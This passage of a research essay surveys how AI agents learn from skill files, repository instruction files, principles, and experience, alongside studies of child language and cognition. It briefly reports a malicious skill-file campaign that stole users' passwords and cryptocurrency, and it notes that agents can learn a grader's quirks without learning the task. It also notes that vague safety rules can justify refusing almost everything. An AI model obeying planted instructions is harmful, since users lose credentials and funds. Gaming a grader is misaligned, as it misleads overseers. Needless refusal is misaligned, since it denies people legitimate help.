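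Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the uncurated collection than with no files, apparently because they followed unhelpful instructions. Bad instructions can also be deliberate. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack that put nearly 1,200 malicious skill files in a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency from users.

An agent can recover much of the loss by exploring the task and then rewriting the files it found to fit that task, if those files were reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of computer work that comes with no curated files, searching for files and rewriting them raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

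The layout of a file has a smaller effect. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared long single files with short ones that point to supporting documents, keeping the knowledge the same. Agents with the short version consulted about three times as many documents but passed only 17 more of 410 trials.

### Files that improve through trial

The poor results of self-written files seemed to show that useful procedures have to come from people. In October 2026, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, reported that agents could produce better files than people if they could try them out. All the results below are for GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI:

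| Skill file | All 83 tasks | Software | Mathematics | Cybersecurity | Science | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-written | 42.9% | 41.4% | 36.0% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 67.1% | 37.8% |
| Improved by trial | 60.7% | 65.7% | 92.0% | 51.4% | 57.1% | 26.7% |

The system starts with an almost empty file. One agent attempts the task with it, and a program scores the result. A second agent, which uses the same model, reads the record of the attempt, looks for the action that caused the failure and revises the file. In a task that required exporting the parts of a 3D scene, it traced a failed check to one action and added a script to do the export properly. The system then tests the revised file, and an independent reviewer rejects changes that make no real difference or that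 the first agent never reads. The second agent can try up to four revisions per file.

An agent that writes a procedure before attempting the task can use only what its model has already learned. It has no evidence of where it will fail or which confidently stated advice is wrong. Trial and error provides that evidence. This is close to the learning from experience that Sutton recommends, except that the agent stores what it has learned in a text file instead of in its weights.

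The 4.3-point lead over human-curated files is less secure than the advantage over self-written ones. More than two thirds of it comes from the five mathematics tasks, and on the other 78 tasks the lead is about 1.2 points. The improved files also beat the human-curated ones when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the harness. But human-curated files were at least 10 points better in cybersecurity, science and finance, and in cybersecurity and finance the improved files did no better than no file. Experts in these fields probably know things that an agent can't discover in a few attempts.

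The method also needs a program that can reliably score each attempt, and few offices have one for their routine work. Feedback from such a program can teach an agent the program's peculiarities as well as the task. For example, after a few failed attempts at the earthquake problem, an agent might find the map projection the program accepts without learning anything useful about earthquakes.

Files written from one model's runs can also help another model. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes skill files compiled from successful runs by a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5. On a set of banking tasks, these files raised the pass rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 from 19.1% to 28.9% at its lowest effort setting, and the average gain over eight comparisons was 8.6 points.

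When only a few trials are possible, the quality of an expert's explanation may matter more than the choice of language model that uses it. Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, studied battery design, where engineers have a fast, rough simulation and an accurate one they can run only a few times. An expert described in words what the rough simulation leaves out, and a language model used this to judge which designs needed larger corrections. Across combinations of four qualities of description and four language models, the description accounted for about 93% of the variation in results and the choice of model for about 2%. These results come from a single design problem.

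### Instructions for a code repository

Programmers often put a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a software project to tell AI agents how the project works. More than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones.

Instruction files written by a language model lowered the agents' success rate by 0.5 to 2 points, and files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4. Neither change was statistically reliable, although the developers' files were reliably better than the model-written ones. Both kinds raised costs by roughly 20%. The agents followed the instructions and so tested and explored more, but this rarely turned a failure into a success. Overviews of the project didn't help, perhaps because an agent can read the code for itself.

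Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri then examined attempts that had nearly succeeded. In one, the agent tried again after a login token expired instead of renewing it beforehand, a poor design choice that no fact about the project would have corrected.

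Khatri's experiment had only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. Gloaguen's larger study is therefore stronger evidence. But Khatri also found that a single sentence seemed to help in one project, whose file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set about a third less often and took about a quarter less time, though it solved no more tasks.

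*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) reports similar results for software skill files. Of the 98 files it covers, only four were labeled "Golden" and two "Harmful". Together with the small gains for software in the first version of SkillsBench, these results suggest that current agents already know most of what people write down about ordinary programming. People who write skill files should probably keep to local conventions and warnings that an agent can't find in the code.

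### When the goal is enough

Sometimes a trained model needs almost no instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each; nobody had to write a skill file on how to solve each one.

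This is the best case for giving a trained model only a goal. Research mathematics is much harder than most of the tasks in SkillsBench, so difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a model needs instructions. A mathematics problem usually states in full what counts as a solution, and a model can learn methods for solving it from textbooks and papers during training. The earthquake task was easier, but an agent had no way to know which map projection its grader required.

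The model still made progress on only about one problem in eleven. Its success doesn't show that written advice would have been useless, because the same model wasn't also tested with it. Advice might have helped, since a good file raised the pass rate on the five mathematics tasks in Tao's experiment from 36% to 92%.

### General and specific principles

People also tell models how to behave, for instance which requests to refuse. A model has to infer more about what to do from a short general principle than from a list of specific ones.

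*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how Anthropic's constitutional AI method turns such principles into training data. People first write the principles. The model then answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticizes each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises its answer. After fine-tuning on the revised answers, the model produces pairs of answers to new requests. A judge model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices guide reinforcement learning.

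*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Kundu and colleagues compared models trained on fairly detailed principles with models trained on a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The single principle worked surprisingly well, and the model trained on it detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings. Specific principles gave developers finer control over the behavior those principles described.

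The general principle worked because the model's training text had already given it some idea of what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues pointed out that this idea may favor the most common views in that text, and that developers may not notice the bias before they release the model.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models as saying that clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment can adapt to new ones. This is a reasonable argument for relying on judgment in unfamiliar cases, but it is the company's view rather than a test result.

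*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that what they say about their own rules matches what they do. It found a practical problem with general principles. The models tended to give the same broad principles for many kinds of request, and these sounded sensible but ruled out almost nothing. A rule such as "be safe" could even justify refusing almost every request. *Self-CTRL* therefore asks for specific criteria for when to refuse, and uses several judge models with different tendencies so that one judge's loose reading can't decide the result.

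Specific criteria are easier to check than general principles, but they leave gaps. For example, a rule against revealing a private person's home address gives a judge something definite to look for, but it doesn't cover a request for the route that person runs every morning. A general principle about privacy might cover that request, if the model learned a suitable idea of privacy in training.

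## What human learning shows

People learn from far less data than language models need, so every side in this dispute cites human learning as evidence. Marcus, Lake and their colleagues point to what infants seem to know from the start. Sutton points to how animals learn by trial and error, and others point to everything people inherit from earlier generations. These arguments are about different questions: what a learner starts with, whether it does better when someone tells it the method, and whether evolution should count as part of its training.

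### Core knowledge

Spelke (2024) argues in *Précis of What Babies Know* that children learn quickly because they start with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which cover places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Chollet also drew his shorter list from infant psychology.

Infants can't report what they know, but they tend to look longer at things that seem new to them, so psychologists measure how long they look. In 1983 Kellman and Spelke kept showing four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block until the infants lost interest. They then removed the block and showed one long rod or two short ones with a gap between them. If the original rod had stood still, the infants looked at both for about the same time. If its visible ends had moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests they had assumed the ends belonged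 to a single rod.

Four-month-old infants have had time to learn something about moving objects. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke assumes core knowledge is an innate product of evolution and so doesn't explain how it develops. Experiments with newborns answer part of this objection. Newborns see a partly hidden rod as one object, though only when it moves in rapid jumps. Newly hatched chicks have similar abilities. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, infants a few hours old look longer at groups of objects whose number matches a series of sounds. Such abilities can't depend on much visual experience, but how they arise is still unclear.

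A brain might acquire some of its "innate" knowledge through a process like training, by practicing on data it generates itself. In fetal mice, cells in the retina produce patterns of activity much like those that moving forward produces in an animal that can see. Spelke suggests that these patterns could create or sharpen depth perception before the animal can see. If so, finding an ability at birth doesn't mean that a network's designer has to build it in by hand.

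Core knowledge also seems to be a soft bias, in Wilson's sense, at least after infancy. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, Liu and Xu (2025) found that people set such principles aside after seeing a small amount of counterevidence on a screen. People may do this more readily for events on a screen than for real ones, but the result supports giving networks assumptions that data can override.

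### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky made a similar claim about grammar in his argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A child hears a limited number of sentences, which fit many possible rules, and parents rarely explain which sentences are wrong. Yet children learn the same rules as the people around them. Chomsky concluded that children must have innate biases specific to language.

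English yes-or-no questions are the standard example. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child could infer that the rule is to move the first "is" or to move the one in the main clause. Both rules work for simple sentences, but the first turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In 1987 Crain and Nakayama had children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions formed from sentences that contained "is" twice. The younger children made many mistakes, but none of the children moved the wrong "is".

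Critics reply that children may hear enough evidence. One count found that sentences that could settle the matter make up less than 0.1% of what parents say to children. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) found 0.22% in its own collection of text. At that higher rate, and at five words per sentence, a child who had heard ten million words would have heard about 4,400 such sentences. Related sentences could also provide indirect evidence.

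Yang and colleagues tested the indirect evidence by removing the direct examples from training text that resembles what children hear. About three quarters of this text was transcribed speech. They trained transformers on the filtered text, then gave them pairs of sentences and counted how often they gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words, direct examples included |
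|---|---|---|---|
| Forming yes-or-no questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Whom "himself" or "herself" can refer to | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Which parts of a sentence "who" or "what" can ask about | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% |

The networks improved on three of the four rules as they got more text, even without direct examples. A general learner can therefore learn some of the structure that Chomsky thought had to be innate. But the networks barely beat chance at forming questions, and more text didn't help. GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on questions. The much newer GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type of sentence, although its training data probably also included linguists' discussions of these rules. A large enough body of text seems to contain the evidence needed to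 learn the rules, but children learn them from far less language.

Yang and colleagues also built biases from linguistics and psychology into their networks, such as attention that follows the grammatical structure of a sentence. The biases improved the networks' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. Even if children have an innate bias for grammar, nobody has yet described it well enough to give it to a network.

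### Networks on a child's budget

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits a network's training text to 10 million or 100 million words.

The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs like those in the previous experiment but covering more ordinary grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% for networks trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined judgments score 96%.

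Even these scores overstate how efficiently the networks learn, because most of them read the same text several times. A network that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion, while a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words once. The organizers set no limit on passes in the first two years and have since allowed at most ten. The limit may help explain why the 2026 scores are no higher. In early May the best English score for 100 million words was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). For 10 million words, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% for its own network and 71.7% for an official baseline in July.

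Networks trained on speech to children did no better on BLiMP than networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues think this suggests that children and networks learn in different ways. They conclude that the results do not settle whether Chomsky was right. That seems correct, since a network's failure at this scale could come from a poor training method as easily as from the lack of an innate grammar.

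Children also see what people are talking about. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with the words people said at about the same time. When it then had to pick which of four pictures showed a given object, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, got 66.7%.

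The network learned from recordings of only about 1% of one child's waking hours, with no special rules for learning words. This is good evidence that a general learner can pick up some nouns from one child's experience. But the network received written transcripts in which the words were already separate, and it learned only to connect names with pictures. A two-year-old can also speak and combine words into new sentences.

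### Training a prior into a network

A network can get a useful starting bias from training instead of from its architecture. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) gave an ordinary network such a bias through metalearning, which trains a network to get better at learning.

They wrote a program that invents artificial languages and favors those with short rules. One such language consists of the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, a pattern of repetition like the one in "the vase on the table in the library". In each round, a copy of the network trains on a few strings from a new language and takes a test on others. The researchers then adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would do better. If the copy takes a single training step, the calculation is

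$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\beta\,\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{test}}(\theta')$$

where θ stands for the starting weights, θ′ for the copy's weights after training, and α and β for the sizes of the two adjustments.

On 56 languages it had not practiced on, the resulting network did almost as well as a symbolic program designed for the purpose. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the symbolic program. The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children, the network had a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words it was choosing between) of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary network. The difference was larger with a small network and one thirty-second of the text, at 51.2 compared with 57.4.

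Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that distilling a prior into a network only gives it a good starting point. A true prior would keep favoring simple rules throughout training, but this network began to overfit its examples if training continued. They also point out that the original test considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. They tested a language in which each string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, the network correctly predicted where strings should end if they had up to 38 As, but failed on all the longer strings they tried.

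So the network generalized well beyond its examples but did not learn the rule, much like the system Marcus mentions that could add six 1s but not seven. The experiment still shows that designers can supply a helpful bias through practice data without changing the architecture. But they have to know which bias they want, as McCoy and Griffiths did when they wrote the program that made short rules more common.

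### Being told and finding out

Spelke notes that very little of what children learn in their first six years comes from explicit teaching. For school subjects, however, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argue in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) that novices learn better when a teacher shows them the method. They reason that working memory can hold only a few new items at once. A student who searches for a solution has to keep track of the goal, the current position and the possible moves, which leaves little capacity for learning a method that will work next time.

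Klahr and Nigam (2004) compared explicit instruction with unguided practice in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*. Third and fourth graders had to find out what affects how far a ball rolls after leaving a ramp. A fair experiment changes one thing at a time, such as the ramp's steepness, and keeps the rest the same. One group saw fair and unfair experiments and heard an explanation of the difference, while the other used the same ramps without guidance. Afterwards, 77% of the first group and 23% of the second designed at least three fair experiments out of four.

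A week later the children judged other students' science posters. Those who had mastered the method did equally well whether they had been taught it or had discovered it themselves, so discovering it gave them no deeper understanding. The children who discovered it may also have been unusually able, and if so, teaching brought less able children to the same level. But in *Direct Instruction vs. Discovery* (2007), Dean and Kuhn followed children for several months and found that one lesson was not enough for lasting skill. Children who spent weeks on related problems did better, whether or not they also had the lesson.

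*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combines the results of 164 studies. In 580 comparisons, explicit teaching beat unassisted discovery by 0.38 standard deviations, which puts the average explicitly taught student ahead of about 65% of those who learned by unassisted discovery. In another 360 comparisons, discovery with help, including feedback, hints and worked examples, beat other kinds of teaching by 0.30 standard deviations.

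This second result supports Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), who replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning* that Kirschner and his co-authors had treated inquiry as if it meant no guidance. In a well-run inquiry class, students investigate a question while the teacher breaks it into manageable parts and explains ideas when students need them. The evidence is therefore much stronger against leaving novices alone than against letting them explore.

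Worked examples are especially useful to beginners. Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students who alternated between studying solutions and solving problems learned faster than students who only solved problems. As students gain experience, the advantage shrinks and can reverse. An expert already has a method in long-term memory, so reading someone else's steps and comparing them with that method takes effort without teaching anything new.

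Networks show patterns similar to those in human learning, but for different reasons. Worked steps let Bai and colleagues' network learn multiplication, and the researchers then gradually removed them, as a good teacher might. Skill files helped agents much more in healthcare than in software, where the models already knew most of the content. But a network in training fails because the gradient or the reward contains too little information, not because it runs out of working memory while searching for a method. Experiments on networks are better evidence of this than studies of schoolchildren.

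Feedback from a teacher also helps small networks less than the classroom results might suggest. In 2025 the BabyLM organizers let larger models correct or score a small network's writing. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was less effective than training on ordinary text.

### Evolution as training

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals rely on learning much less than AI researchers tend to assume. Spiders, for example, are born ready to hunt. Evolution produced this ability, but animals can inherit only what fits in the genome.

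The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Naming the target of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates the ratio to be at least a million. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its list would need less than 60,000 bits and would fit in its genome, which holds about 200 million.

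Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In a large brain, genes can contain only general rules for growing connections, such as which types of cell should link up. This fits both sides of the dispute, because animals start life with strong biases, but those biases have to be compact. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals with a tighter bottleneck should depend more on learning after birth. Researchers have imitated the bottleneck by having a small network generate the weights of a larger one, which favors simple patterns that are more likely to generalize.

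Pretraining resembles evolution in that it happens before a model begins any particular job, but it can pass on much more information. A language model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has room for nearly 20 times as much information as the human genome. It can therefore start a job with facts and worked solutions that no baby inherits, and in that respect pretraining is closer to years of reading than to evolution.

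In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask uses evolution to argue against learning everything from scratch. He estimates that repeating evolution might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, whereas training a current AI model takes about 10²⁶. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take about 120 years.

The estimate of 10⁵⁰ operations assumes that a machine would need about as much experience as evolution used, and it counts the neural activity of every organism that contributed. Over the 4.5 billion years that Trask allows, that is about 7 × 10³² operations per second, or 700 per second for each of the 10³⁰ organisms he mentions. But nearly all organisms are microbes, which have no neurons. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations, a billion times fewer.

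Even the lower figure is far out of reach, but Sutton doesn't propose to repeat evolution. His agents would start with learning algorithms that people designed, and gradient descent learns far more from each example than random mutation does. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned Go in days. The argument is stronger against a true blank slate than against a well-designed learner that starts without human data.

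### Culture and imitation

Trask's better point is that people inherit knowledge outside their genes. He writes that animals keep getting hit by cars partly because those that learn of the danger can't tell the others. Physicists, by contrast, don't have to reinvent calculus. Training on text gives a language model access to the same inherited knowledge.

Sutton told Patel that infants don't learn by imitation. He said that babies wave their arms, move their eyes and make sounds without anyone showing them the right movements. A child may want to make the same sound as a parent but has to discover by trial and error how to move its mouth. When Patel brought up skills passed on through culture, such as hunting seals in the Arctic, Sutton called cultural learning a small addition to the basic process of trial, error and prediction.

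Infants clearly do imitate in a broader sense. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. When the adult's hands had been free, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the others used their hands. The infants seem to have worked out that she used her head in the second case because her hands were occupied, though other researchers have proposed simpler explanations.

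This result is compatible with Sutton's point about movements, because an infant who copies an action still has to find the muscle commands. A language model's training text contains the exact token it should produce, so pretraining is more direct imitation than anything a child does. This difference weakens the comparison between language models and children, but it isn't a reason to avoid training networks by imitation when useful data is available.

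### Incentive and practice

Many complaints that networks learn less well than people may arise because the networks were trained for something else. Irie and Lake (2024) argue in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that training usually neither rewards the ability critics want nor gives the network a chance to practice it. Catastrophic forgetting, the main obstacle for Oak Lab, is one example. While a network trains on a second task, its loss depends only on that task, so forgetting the first does not increase the loss.

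They recommend metalearning again, this time with the whole lesson in the network's input. An episode might show that "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means BB, then test the network on "skip twice", for which the correct answer is AA. The next episode gives the words different meanings, so the network can't memorize them and has to learn how "twice" works from the examples it is given. Over thousands of episodes, training directly rewards combining familiar parts in new ways, an ability that Marcus and others thought would need symbolic machinery. Well and colleagues note that such networks tend to fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on.

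Irie and Lake contrast this with hoping that an ability will emerge from training for a different goal. They think large language models do well partly because ordinary text already contains similar practice. For example, a web page may define a new term and then use it, so a model that learns from the definition will predict the rest of the page better.

This analogy with people transfers better than most because it concerns what the learner practices, so brains and networks don't have to work alike. It is also the hardest to check in children, because nobody has a full record of a child's practice like the list of training episodes a researcher can make for a network. Irie and Lake ask whether everyday life gives children the right incentives and practice for the generalizations they make. Children may also create much of their practice through play, whereas a person had to write the program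 that generated the network's episodes.
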